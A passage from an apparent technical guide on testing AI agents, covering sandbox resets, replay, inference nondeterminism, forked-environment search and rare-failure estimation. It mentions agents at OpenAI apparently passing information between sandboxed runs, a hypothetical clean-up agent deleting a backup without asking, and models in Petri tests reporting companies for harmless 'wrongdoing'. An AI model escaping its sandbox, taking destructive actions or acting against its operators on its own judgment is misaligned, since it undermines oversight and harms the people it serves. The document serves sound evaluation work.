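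To check the reset for actions that reach other systems, the evaluator can connect a test service that logs each request outside the snapshot. A script requests one payment, the evaluator restores the state from before the payment, and the script runs again. The log should then show two requests, but the simulated account should show only one payment. If the account shows two, the snapshot did not include it.

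To find leaks between runs, the evaluator can plant markers. In one run, a script writes a different random string to every place the agent can reach: its home directory, the temporary directory, the database, the package cache and any shared server. After the reset, a second run searches for the strings, and any it finds identifies the place that leaked. Another run should search while the first is still going, because the agents at OpenAI communicated with others working at the same time as well as with later ones. A marker on the package server would have exposed that connection in minutes.

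Markers only test the places that the evaluator thought of, and OpenAI's agents found one that its engineers had not blocked. A log of all network traffic leaving the sandboxes covers some of the others. If later runs of the same task succeed more often than earlier ones, information may be leaking between them, or the provider may have changed the model. To tell these apart, the evaluator can run some later attempts on a separate machine with no shared services. If the improvement shows up there too, a leak between the sandboxes is not the cause.

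## Making a run repeat exactly

A complete reset gives every run the same starting point, but the runs diverge as soon as the model writes something different. Sometimes an evaluator needs a run to repeat exactly, for instance to find out why the agent deleted a backup or to let an outside reviewer confirm that it did. There are two ways to attempt this, and they prove different things.

One way to repeat a run exactly is to replay it with the model's recorded outputs. If the server goes through the same steps and the disk ends up the same, the record is complete enough to reconstruct what happened. But a matching replay is no evidence about the model, because a forged output would replay just as well.

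The other way is to recompute the outputs, by giving the model the same input again and checking that it writes the same text. A match shows that this model, with these settings, produces that text from that input. If the evaluator then changes one word of the input and the output changes, the new word caused the difference, not variation in the server. Recomputing requires control over the machines that run the model, which users of hosted models don't have.

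Software that offers "replay" may not rerun anything. The recorder described in *NovaFabric* (2026) has a "mocked" mode that reruns the recorded command with the stored model and tool results. Its "exact" mode only checks that the record contains a fixed environment and a seed for every model call, without running anything. Even with the same seed, a remote model may still return different output.

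### How a debugger replays a program

Programmers worked out the environment's half of the problem long before there were agents. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had tests that failed only once in thousands of runs, so its engineers built a tool called rr that records a failure once and replays it as often as needed. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, explain that a processor is mostly deterministic: from the same memory, the same instructions give the same result. rr therefore doesn't need to record everything the processor does. It logs only the inputs that the program itself does not determine:

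- When the program asks the operating system for something, such as a file's contents, the time or data from a device, rr logs the answer.
- When the operating system interrupts the program, rr logs the exact point. It identifies the point by counting the conditional branches the program has executed and noting the contents of the processor's registers.
- When a program has several threads (parts that run at the same time), their order can vary. rr runs one thread at a time and logs each switch.
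- A few processor instructions give unpredictable results. rr intercepts the one that reads the processor's time-stamp counter and logs its value. It patches the library in which its developers found the random-number instruction.

During replay, rr skips each request to the operating system and writes the logged answer into the program's memory. The replay doesn't open files or send messages, so replaying a payment can't cause a second one. But the program can't depart from the recording, because the files it appears to have open were never opened. An evaluator who wants to fork the run and try a different continuation needs a real environment in the state it had at that point.

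Programs that do little in parallel take less than twice as long to run when rr records them, and the rr website lists slowdowns as low as 1.2 times on Firefox's tests. Highly parallel programs slow down much more because rr confines them to one processor core. In *To Catch a Failure*, published in Communications of the ACM, O'Callahan says record and replay "tends to be all or nothing". A program that receives one wrong input during replay usually ends up in a very different state.

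### Repeating an agent's actions

Most evaluators of agents don't record at this level. They log the agent's commands and rerun them in a fresh container, or record the network traffic if the agent is using a website. This can work very well. *The Replay Gap* (2026) reports that only one of 11,702 repeated actions gave a different return code, the number that shows whether a command succeeded or failed. But return codes are a lenient test, because a command that generates a random password returns the same code whatever the password is.

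*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares the printed output instead, after removing some expected differences. By that test, 70 of 94 software-repair runs replayed exactly. The rest printed values that vary between runs, such as random tokens or the order of items in an unordered collection. The researchers dropped those runs because continuing from a different state would have measured a different history.

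Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured how much one unlogged input can matter. They took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps such as a phone and a music service. They reran the agent's recorded code from each run twice, once with the declared random seed and once with the random number generator also reset to that seed before every step.

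| What the replay had to reproduce | Declared seed | Generator reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, databases and score | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Databases and score | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Score only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the failures in the first row were minor. In 25 runs, the printed expiry details of a login token differed, but 24 of these still reached the recorded final databases, and Liu and Lu could not measure the other one. A live agent would have read the changed text, though, and might have reacted to it. Four other runs were more worrying because they printed the right output and got the right score but left different data in the phone's database. An evaluator comparing only transcripts and scores would have accepted them.

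A replay can pass every check and still be a bad place to fork from. One run passed under both settings, but the app had issued 20 different login tokens with the declared seed and the same token every time with the repeated resets. After each replay, Liu and Lu ran the same extra program, which logged out of the current session and then used the first token to add a playlist. This worked with the declared seed, but with the repeated resets the app rejected the request because logging out had cancelled the only token. The login service kept its list of cancelled tokens in memory, which none of the checks covered.

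### Why temperature zero does not fix the text

Runs differ even at temperature zero partly because rounding slightly changes the tokens' probabilities. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and the order of additions affects the rounding:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, shows that a graphics chip gets results identical to the last bit when it multiplies the same two large tables of numbers a thousand times. Differences between repeated runs of a language model therefore aren't caused by the unpredictable order in which the chip's thousands of small processors finish, although that is a common explanation.

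The output can vary because the server handles several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch determines how the server divides up each sum. In a large batch, one core can add up a whole sum for one request. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the server may split the sum among several cores and combine the parts, which changes the rounding. The text one user receives can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

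Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 responses. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The remedy is batch invariance, which means adding the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. This required new code for the three operations in the model that contain long sums. With the new code, all 1,000 answers were identical, but it ran more slowly. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

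Even with batch invariance, a model can produce different text on different machines. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of GPUs also affect the text, so an evaluator who wants to repeat a run exactly has to record both and match them later.

### Checking the tokens afterwards

Batch invariance slows down every request in the batch, even if only one of them has to be repeatable. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, let the server work at full speed and correct the differences afterwards:

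1. The server generates, say, 32 tokens in the ordinary way, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It runs those tokens through the same model again, in a batch of fixed size. The fixed size keeps the order of the additions the same every time.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the next token from the checking pass, discards the rest and continues from there.
4. It replaces the intermediate results stored during generation with those from the checking pass. Otherwise small rounding differences could affect later tokens, even when all the tokens so far had matched.

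The user receives only tokens that have passed the check. Checking 32 tokens is faster than generating them because the model can process them all at once instead of one by one. More than half the requests needed no correction. Longer stretches make each check more efficient but waste more work after a mismatch. The server regenerated 6.8% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46% when it checked 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short stretches from several requests together.

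In one test, the server handled eleven requests, one of which had to be repeatable. It produced 931 tokens per second with no guarantee of repeatability, 415 with the batch-invariant mode of SGLang, a widely used server program, and 911 with LLM-42. LLM-42's advantage shrinks if an evaluator needs every request to be repeatable, but even then it was faster than SGLang's mode in all but one of the workloads that Gond and colleagues tried. They tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters, which is far smaller than the models in most current agents.

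### Caches and compressed weights

An agent sends its whole transcript to the model at every step. To save work, most server programs by default keep the intermediate results for the part they have already processed and compute only the new part. This is called prefix caching, and it also changes the order in which the server adds numbers.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect of caching on 80 multi-step tool-use tasks at temperature zero. The server handled one request at a time, so batching could not affect the results. With caching off, a second run reproduced every token in all ten combinations of model, server program and weight format. Turning caching on changed the course of 37.4% of the tasks for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary 16-bit weights, and 82.5% with weights compressed to about four bits each, as people often do to fit a model on a smaller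 machine.

Most of the increase in divergence seems to come from the arithmetic that servers use for compressed weights, rather than from the weights themselves. When the researchers expanded the weights back into the 16-bit format and ran them with the 16-bit code, the divergence fell to about the 16-bit level.

Repeated runs with caching on could also differ, because the cache still held results from earlier requests. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, has a second cache that stores whole conversations. With this cache at its default setting, 31 of the 80 tasks differed between two identical runs, but only one did with it off. When the researchers restored the caches to a known state, cached runs repeated exactly too.

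If a run has to be repeatable, the snapshot should include the model server's prefix cache. Suppose an evaluator forks 200 continuations from one snapshot, all using the same model server. The first may process the transcript from scratch while the other 199 read it from the cache, so they start from slightly different states. The simplest solution is to turn off prefix caching, which makes runs slower. The server's logs can confirm that the cache is unused, which is worth checking because llama.cpp's command for erasing it reported success but left the contents in place.

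### From one token to a different run

Rounding does not change most tokens. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found that a token's probability hardly varies between runs when it is close to 0 or 1, but varies noticeably when it is between about 0.1 and 0.9. The text changes when two candidate tokens are nearly tied.

In the clean-up test, the agent's ninth reply might begin "This copy", with the next word 50.0% likely to be "looks" and 49.9% likely to be "may". A tiny rounding difference reverses their order, so one run writes "This copy looks outdated" and deletes the directory, while the other writes "This copy may be the only one" and asks the administrator. Gond and colleagues measured how far plain text diverges after such a change. Two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, they had almost no matching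 tokens at the same positions.

In *AgentReplay*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent 50 times at temperature zero on one task from SymPy, a mathematics library. In 31 of the runs, the agent got stuck repeating tool calls and text without making progress, and the longest run produced 7.67 times the average amount of output. An evaluator who ran the task once, expecting temperature zero to make the result repeatable, could have seen either a normal attempt or one stuck in a loop.

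### Reporting how well a run repeats

Since hosted models won't repeat exactly, Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, reports an action-match rate instead of claiming that a run is reproducible:

action-match rate = steps at which the model takes the recorded action ÷ steps tested

The evaluator should give the model the recorded context at every step, even if the model chose a different action at the previous step. Otherwise one early difference puts the model in a new situation, and comparing its later choices with the recorded ones means little.

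The evaluator also has to decide beforehand what counts as the same action. `rm -r old` and `rm -rf /data/old` are different text, but both delete the backup. A text-similarity measure, like the one in *NovaFabric*'s "semantic" mode, would rate `rm -r old` and `ls -r old` as close, although the second only lists the files. For tool calls, comparing the tool name and the arguments that affect the result is usually better.

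An average match rate can hide poor repeatability at an important step. Suppose the evaluator tests a 20-step run 50 times, and 970 of the 1,000 actions match the recorded ones, a rate of 97%. If all 30 mismatches are at the ninth step, where the recorded action is deleting the backup, the agent repeats that action only 40% of the time. The report should therefore give the match rate for each step and the number of attempts behind it. It should also give the settings that the program actually sent to the model, which *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends recording alongside the ones the evaluator requested.

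A low rate of exact replay means different things depending on how the model is run. Shah found that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed replayed exactly, so any mismatch in that setup suggests that the evaluator failed to record or restore something. With a hosted model at an ordinary temperature, mismatches are normal, and the rate mostly measures how widely the model spread its probability across possible outputs.

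### One path or the whole distribution

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that evaluators should not want repeatable outputs, because a language model defines a distribution over possible answers and reducing it to one answer per prompt hides the rare, dangerous ones. They report that harmful outputs which never appeared in deterministic runs did appear when they sampled many answers to many versions of a prompt. Some of that difference must come from the varied prompts rather than the sampling, but their argument doesn't depend on the difference.

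In the server example, an agent that deletes the backup in 7% of continuations at its normal temperature may never do so at temperature zero, because deletion is not its most probable choice. If deletion were slightly more probable than the alternative, the agent might delete the backup every time. Neither result predicts what the company's users will see. This is why *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses tools that always return the same output for the same input but leaves the model's temperature at 1.0, the usual default.

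The objection is a good one against testing at temperature zero, but it doesn't apply to repeatable computation in general. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, simulations that use random numbers have always let anyone who knows the seed reproduce the random draws. The evaluator can run the agent at its normal temperature with 200 different seeds and get 200 different runs. If seed 113 leads to a deletion, an investigator can rerun it and watch the deletion happen.

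SGLang has a sampler that does this. From the seed, it computes a noise value gᵢ for each token i and adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability pᵢ. It then picks the token with the highest total:

next token = the i with the largest (log pᵢ + gᵢ)

The noise is drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which makes each token win with exactly its own probability pᵢ. Choices across many seeds therefore follow the model's distribution, while any one seed always gives the same choice for the same input. The evaluator should fix the list of seeds before seeing any results, and can use the same list on both sides of a comparison. The seeds make a run repeat exactly only if the server also controls rounding and caching, because a small change in pᵢ can change which token wins.

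rr's developers took a similar approach when some Firefox failures didn't appear even in 100,000 test runs, partly because running one thread at a time made certain orders of events unlikely. They added a "chaos mode" that randomizes the order while rr records it, so rare failures happen more often and each one can still be replayed.

A small part of the objection remains, because a controlled test uses one fixed way of doing the arithmetic, while users' requests run in batches of different sizes with caches in different states. This may not matter much for ordinary scores. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, caching changed some answers to school mathematics problems from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net effect on accuracy. But that experiment was far too small to detect a change in the rate of a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs. An evaluator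 who needs to measure such a rate can run part of the sample on the ordinary server, without the deterministic settings, and compare the results.

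## Enumerating what an agent does by forking its environment

An agent that makes a particular choice once in 5,000 runs will probably not make it at all in a test of 1,000. Repeating those runs exactly wouldn't help, because it only reproduces choices the agent has already made. An evaluator who can fork the environment can instead stop at every decision and follow each action the agent could take, however unlikely.

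### The procedure

Suppose the clean-up agent has four actions to choose from at each step: list the largest directories, compress the old logs, delete the temporary files, or delete `/data/old`. The evaluator can enumerate what might happen as follows:

1. Take a snapshot when the agent is about to act.
2. List the actions available at that point.
3. Fork once per action and carry out each action in its own copy of the server.
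4. Check each new state for the failure, which here is a missing backup. If two copies have reached identical states, keep only one of them.
5. Repeat from every remaining state, up to a fixed number of steps.

Merging identical states in step 4 can save a lot of work. Compressing the logs and then deleting the temporary files leaves the same disk as doing it the other way round, so the evaluator needs to continue from only one of the two copies. An agent that can delete ten separate directories could delete them all in 3,628,800 different orders, but only 1,024 combinations of directories could be left on the disk.

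This works for questions about the server but not about the agent. An agent reads its own transcript before every action, so the same commands in a different order give it a different input. It might delete the backup after one order and not after the other. Almost no two branches are identical once the state includes the agent's context.

Without merging, four possible actions at each of ten steps give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 paths. Even if the evaluator runs the steps that paths share only once, there are 1,398,100 actions to carry out. At 3.34 seconds each, the median that Wu, Chang and colleagues recorded, this would take 54 days on one machine, and an eleventh step would raise that to about seven months. Fast cloning, like that of Guo and colleagues, avoids restarting programs at every branch but doesn't reduce the number of branches.

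### What "all behaviors" means in software checking

The procedure comes from model checking, in which a program explores the states a system can reach and tests whether they meet a requirement. Early model checkers worked on simplified descriptions of software. *Software Model Checking* (Godefroid, 2003) describes VeriSoft, a tool from Bell Laboratories that runs the software itself.

VeriSoft looks for errors in systems where several processes run at once and the result depends on their order. It pauses each process just before that process communicates with another, for instance by sending a message, then lets one of them continue. It works through all the possible orders by letting a different process go first each time. If the inputs can vary too, the tester marks the choice in the code and VeriSoft tries each value.

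Each process is deterministic, so two executions can differ only in the order and the marked choices. Because VeriSoft controls both, it can guarantee "complete coverage of the state space up to some depth". Godefroid warns that the guarantee fails if anything else varies outside the tool's control. In an agent's environment, that could be the clock, a random seed or an outside service.

VeriSoft returns to an earlier state by restarting the system and repeating the operations that led there, rather than by restoring a snapshot. It keeps no record of the states it has visited, so it can't tell when two paths reach the same state. In a standard exercise with four processes competing for shared resources, a plain search of this kind carried out 386,816 operations, while a search that stored visited states needed 708.

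Godefroid solved this by identifying operations that don't affect each other and trying them in only one order. VeriSoft then needed fewer operations than the search that stored its states. An evaluator could do the same with compressing logs and deleting temporary files if the two involve different directories, though again only for questions about the server.

Godefroid's *Between Testing and Verification* compares the different compromises that later tools made. Java PathFinder runs Java programs in a virtual machine and stores their states, so it can merge them, but it can handle only certain sizes and types of program. CMC saves memory by storing a short code computed from part of each state. It can therefore mistake a new state for an old one and skip everything that follows, so it no longer guarantees coverage. An evaluator who compares two servers' files but not their running processes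 risks the same mistake.

Even when a search covers every execution up to its depth limit, how much it shows depends on that limit. Godefroid notes that exploring every execution with up to 50 messages is often enough to test a communication protocol thoroughly, because protocols need few messages. Fifty reads and writes of shared memory, by contrast, cover only a tiny part of what most programs do. Likewise, an agent may be able to clean up a disk in five shell commands, but not write an application. Godefroid considers model checking closer to "super testing" than to strict proof.

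An agent's language model can write any command, so "all behaviors" means only all sequences of the listed actions, from this snapshot, up to this depth. If the list includes `rm -r old` but not `find old -delete`, a search that finds no deletion doesn't show that the backup is safe.

The evaluator can avoid this gap by making the agent's tools accept only the listed actions. If no sequence of five permitted actions deletes the backup, no agent with those tools can delete it in five steps. This is a stronger result than any number of test runs could give, and it still holds when the company switches to a new model.

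Without an enforced list, the evaluator has to find out which actions the agent would choose. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) did this for small simulated worlds in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*. In one, the model had to cross a frozen lake of 16 squares without falling through a hole, and the ice often sent it sideways. They asked the model for its move at each square it could reach, and a model checker then calculated the exact probability of each outcome. This was possible with only one query per square because the model saw only its current position, not how it got there, and a fixed seed made it choose the same move every time. Neither condition holds for an agent that keeps a transcript and samples its actions.

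To apply model checking to such agents, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) includes the agent's memory and past tool calls in the state and checks facts such as whether the agent has exposed personal data. If the agent's choices are random, the checker also needs the probability of each choice.

### The bound from covered probability

If the environment always responds to an action in the same way, an evaluator who knows the probability of each action can multiply the probabilities along a path to get the probability of the whole path. The evaluator can then bound the failure rate without exploring every path.

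At any point in the search, every possible run belongs to one of three groups. The evaluator has followed some paths to a safe end, with total probability S, and others to a failure, with total probability F. The remaining paths, with total probability U, are unexplored. The three add up to 1. In the best case, none of the unexplored paths fail, and in the worst case, all of them do:

F ≤ failure rate ≤ F + U

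Suppose the explored paths cover 97% of the probability, and 0.1 percentage points of that lead to a deleted backup. The failure rate is then between 0.1% and 3.1%. Unlike the bound from clean test runs, this one has no confidence level, because it doesn't depend on random sampling.

In this example, nearly all of the upper bound comes from the unexplored 3%. Even if no explored path had failed, the bound would be 3%, whereas 3,000 runs from the start without a failure would give a bound of 0.1%. To match that bound, the evaluator would have to explore 99.9% of the probability, which gets harder with each additional step. Following actions that account for 99% of the probability at each step covers only 90.4% after ten steps. Covering 99.9% after ten steps would require following actions that account for 99.99% at each step.

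Enumeration is better than ordinary testing at finding a particular rare failure. If an agent has a 1 in 5,000 chance per run of issuing an unusual command that leads to deletion, an evaluator who forks on that command finds the failure at once and can calculate its probability. Ordinary testing would take 5,000 runs on average to find it.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates this kind of bound for a model's text, treating each token as an action. It keeps a tree of partial answers. It repeatedly takes the most probable one, runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and adds the results to the tree. When an answer is complete, a fixed program checks it. The bounds are valid after every step, so the user can stop at any time. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploration resolves every partial answer above a chosen probability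 with fewer model runs.

On 300 prompts meant to provoke toxic text, with answers of up to 32 tokens, BEAVER gave an average range of 3% to 32% for the probability that Gemma-3-12B's answer would be non-toxic. The sampling method used for comparison gave a range of 2% to 95%.

That comparison favors BEAVER, because the sampling method added up only the probabilities of the distinct answers it had drawn. The same amount of computation would produce at least 78 full answers to each prompt. Counting the toxic ones would estimate the rate to within about 11 percentage points, though with 95% confidence rather than certainty. BEAVER's range is nearly 30 points wide even for answers no longer than about 25 words, so exact bounds on a whole agent run are a long way off.

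Some methods make the search manageable by leaving out less probable text. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025), also by Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, considers only the most probable tokens at each step. Its proofs apply to a model restricted to those tokens, but not to the original model, which sometimes chooses others.

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, extend the search to agents with a system called BOA. Its tree alternates between the model's text, which it explores four tokens at a time, and the responses of the tools. BOA drops any path that is much less probable than a typical text of the same length. It defines its safety score using only the paths it keeps:

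safety score = probability of the safe paths kept ÷ probability of all the paths kept

In the example with 97% coverage, the score would be 96.9/97, or 99.9%. This calculation leaves out the unexplored 3%, so even a perfect score is compatible with any failure rate on the paths BOA dropped.

BOA finds failures that simpler tests miss. Lin and colleagues tested four open models on prompts from a set of agent-safety tests. They first ran each model once, always taking the most probable token, as the original tests do. On the prompts where all four models behaved safely in that run, the best model's average score with BOA was only 0.88. The search took two to six minutes per prompt on average.

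The scores are harder to interpret as rates. In the experiments, Lin and colleagues describe the score as the fraction of explored paths that were safe and don't mention the paths' probabilities. Because BOA searches more deeply where unsafe behavior seems more likely, a fraction that ignores those probabilities would make an agent look less safe than it is.

### Why hidden reasoning breaks the calculation

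Many current models write a long passage of reasoning before they act, and users often can't see it. The probability of an action is then a sum over every passage the model could have written, a formula that *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) gives for answers in general:

P(action) = sum over all reasoning texts of P(text) × P(action after that text)

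The agent might delete the backup after reasoning that the directory looks old, that the disk is nearly full, or that nobody has opened the files since March, and it could phrase each of these in countless ways. Any one passage of reasoning is extremely improbable. If the model gives each of 500 tokens a probability of 90%, the whole passage has a probability of about 10⁻²³. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) points out that an answer can still be likely because many passages lead to it, even if none of them dominates. An agent could delete the backup 60% of the time, and a search through a billion passages would still cover almost none of that probability.

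Wadhwa and colleagues handle this by sampling the reasoning and calculating bounds only for the answer that follows. They drew 50 passages of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task from two reasoning models, and ran BEAVER on the answers. The bounds are exact for each passage, but any conclusion about the model as a whole depends on the sample.

Their results also show that an evaluator can't assume a model's action will follow from its reasoning. In a programming task, they selected the passages in which a model had drafted secure code. For 22% of these passages from one model and 49% from the other, the probability of an insecure final answer was still more than 10%.

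With a hosted model, the evaluator may get neither the reasoning nor the token probabilities. The evaluator then has to resample the next action, say 200 times from the same snapshot, group the results by what they do rather than how the model phrased them, and fork once for each distinct action. But an action with a probability of 1% has a 13% chance of not appearing in 200 samples, and without token probabilities the evaluator can't calculate how much probability is unexplored.

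### Estimating the behavior that hasn't appeared

The Good-Turing estimate is a substitute for that calculation. The evaluator runs the agent many times, sorts the runs by behavior and counts the behaviors that occurred exactly once:

estimated probability of unseen behavior = behaviors seen once ÷ number of runs

If 12 behaviors occurred once each in 1,000 runs, the estimated chance that a new run shows a new behavior is 1.2%. This works because if we set aside one of the 1,000 runs at random, the chance that its behavior doesn't appear among the other 999 is 12 in 1,000. A new run is compared with 1,000 runs instead of 999, so its chance of showing something new is about the same.

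Alan Turing developed the method during the Second World War while breaking the Enigma code. *STADS* (2018) brought it into software testing by treating a program's behaviors like species in a forest. If a biologist cataloguing the forest is still finding many species that have been seen only once, the catalogue is probably far from complete.

The result depends on what counts as one behavior. If the evaluator counts every different transcript as its own behavior, nearly all of them will occur only once and the estimate will be close to 100%. If there are only two categories, "deleted the backup" and "did not", the estimate will usually be zero. For the clean-up test, it might be more useful to group runs by which directories the agent deleted and whether it asked the administrator first. It is best to choose the grouping before looking at the runs, since regrouping them afterwards could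 produce almost any figure.

Even with a sensible grouping, the estimate is imprecise. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the average squared error is at most about 0.62/n for n runs, so with 1,000 runs the typical error is no more than about 2.5 percentage points. The error is largest when many runs are one of a kind, so it is probably smaller when only 12 are. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a much weaker guarantee that holds for every possible distribution. With 1,000 runs, the true figure is within 16 percentage points of the estimate with 95% confidence, so an estimate of 1.2% rules out only values above about 17%.

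Small probabilities are especially hard to estimate. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no method can estimate the total probability of unseen outcomes with a small relative error for every distribution, however many runs there are. An estimate of zero therefore doesn't mean that the evaluator has seen everything the agent might do.

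The estimate can also serve as an upper bound on the failure rate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no test has exposed an error, the chance that the next one does can't exceed the chance that it shows something new. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) uses the same argument for tests that reach new code. For an agent, the argument holds if the evaluator never groups a failed run with a safe one.

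If the evaluator knows what failure to look for, though, counting how often it happens gives a better bound. A thousand runs without a deleted backup put the deletion rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence, which is lower than 1.2% and more certain. But that bound applies only to deleted backups. Good-Turing is useful for behavior that nobody has thought to define, because its 1.2% covers everything the agent has not yet done, such as changing the administrator's password or turning off the logs.

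### Testing many agents on one set of branches

A company choosing a clean-up agent may want to compare 100 combinations of models and instructions. A recorded run of one agent is little help in evaluating another, because the two soon choose different actions. *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, by Kearns, Mansour and Ng, shows how forking can make the same data useful for evaluating all 100.

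One method is to build a trajectory tree. Starting from the initial state, a simulator carries out every possible action once and records the response and the reward. It does the same from each new state until it reaches a fixed depth. To score an agent, the evaluator follows the branches the agent would choose and adds up the rewards along the way. The environment may respond differently each time an action is taken, and a single tree records only one response to each action, so the evaluator averages the agent's score over many trees.

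Kearns and colleagues prove that the number of trees needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. For a pass-or-fail task, a standard inequality shows that 738 trees are enough to estimate one agent's success rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. With 1,659 trees, the evaluator can estimate the success rates of 100 agents and be 95% confident that all 100 estimates are within 5 points. Testing each agent separately would take 165,900 runs to reach the same joint confidence.

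The number of trees is small, but with four actions and ten steps, each contains the same 1.4 million actions as the enumeration. Kearns and colleagues therefore suggest building a branch only when an agent reaches it. A hundred agents then need at most 1,000 actions per tree, and fewer if some of them begin with the same actions. Most of the saving over separate runs depends on how much the agents' paths overlap. Agents that take the same actions also get the same responses, so differences in luck affect the comparison less.

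The method assumes that the agent picks from a fixed set of actions, so evaluators must first sort free text into categories. Agents that choose at random are easier to handle. Kearns and colleagues attach a random number to each state, which the agent uses to choose its action, so it always takes the same path through a given tree.

The paper also describes a version without forking, which uses only complete runs from the start with random actions. It has nearly the same theoretical guarantee, but a random run of ten steps with four options at each step has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of matching a particular agent's choices. With forking, an evaluator can go directly to the branches that the agents take.

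For learners, returning to earlier states can make an even larger difference. In *The Power of Resets*, Mhammedi and colleagues apply their result to environments where the agent's observations include a lot of changing detail irrelevant to the task. A learner with resets can find a good strategy in a manageable number of attempts, as long as one of its candidate formulas for predicting rewards is correct. Their first algorithm is far too slow to use in practice, but they add a faster one that works under stricter conditions.

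These theorems are about learning, so they don't show how many forks are enough to measure a failure rate. A learner can ignore parts of the environment once it knows that a good strategy avoids them, but the agent under test might go there anyway, so an evaluator has to consider them.

Evaluators, like learners, have to decide which states are worth returning to. Mhammedi and colleagues point to Go-Explore, a program that repeatedly returns to promising positions in a video game and explores from there. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards are hard to find, it scored far higher than the best programs that always started from the beginning. An evaluator looking for a rare failure can search the same way.

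### An auditor that remembers the branches it abandons

Petri is an open-source tool from Anthropic that searches conversations like this. A researcher describes a situation to test, and a language model, the auditor, plays the user. The auditor also invents any tools the situation requires and the results they return, which raises a separate question about realism. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript.

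Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains how the auditor can roll the conversation back. In its example, the auditor plays someone at the start of a manic episode who hasn't slept for two days and wants to empty their savings and drive to Nevada that night. If the model under test urges the person to talk to someone they trust first, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try again, this time perhaps leaving out the savings and asking for help planning a spontaneous road trip.

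After a rollback, the model under test has no memory of the abandoned branch. This is a proper fork for that model, since both attempts start from exactly the same conversation. The evaluator can compare its answers to the two messages because the first attempt can't have made it suspicious. The auditor, however, still remembers the whole abandoned branch, so it chooses the next message based on what didn't work.

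This makes Petri useful for finding out whether a behavior can happen. In one set of tests, Anthropic placed models in fictional companies where the models came across signs of wrongdoing. Some models tried to report the company even though the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. One such transcript is enough to show that the behavior can happen, however many branches the auditor tried first.

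But the number of failures the auditor finds doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. Suppose a model fails on 2% of the messages an auditor might try. An auditor that rolls back after every refusal has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, even if it learns nothing from them. If it does learn, later attempts are more likely to succeed, and there is no longer a single rate to estimate.

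Good-Turing doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that the runs are independent. Software testers ran into the same problem with greybox fuzzing, in which a program generates random inputs, keeps the ones that reach new code and modifies them further. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* found that the usual estimators greatly underestimate the remaining risk. A tester who relied on them might stop a test that should have run orders of magnitude longer.

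The choice of situations also affects the scores. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran each model on 181 scenarios with two different auditors. Anthropic says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on how many scenarios could provoke the behavior, and that number is largely arbitrary.

After Petri finds a failure, the evaluator can estimate its rate by removing the auditor and resampling the model's reply from the point just before the failure. The count should exclude the original failure, because the evaluator chose this conversation for that failure. The result is a failure rate for this conversation, but how often a real user would write those messages is still unknown.

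## Estimating rare failures from saved states

Multilevel splitting can measure a failure rate as low as 1 in 10,000 with far fewer runs than ordinary testing needs. The evaluator picks milestones on the way to the failure and measures how often the agent gets from each one to the next.

Suppose the agent opens the backup directory in 10% of runs. In 5% of those runs it then judges the backup to be stale, and in 2% of those it deletes the backup without asking the administrator. The deletion rate is the product of the three:

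0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

None of the three rates is especially small, so the evaluator can measure each one separately:

1. Run the agent 1,000 times from the start. When a run reaches the first milestone, save a snapshot, including the agent's context, and stop the run.
2. Divide the number of snapshots by 1,000 to get the first rate.
3. Pick one of these snapshots at random and continue from it until the agent reaches the next milestone or finishes the task. Do this 1,000 times, allowing repeats, and save a snapshot at each arrival.
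4. Continue in the same way from the new snapshots. In the last stage, count the deletions.
5. Multiply the rates.

| Stage | Starting states | Continuations | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the directory | The initial snapshot | 1,000 | 100 |
| Judges the backup stale | About 100 snapshots | 1,000 | 50 |
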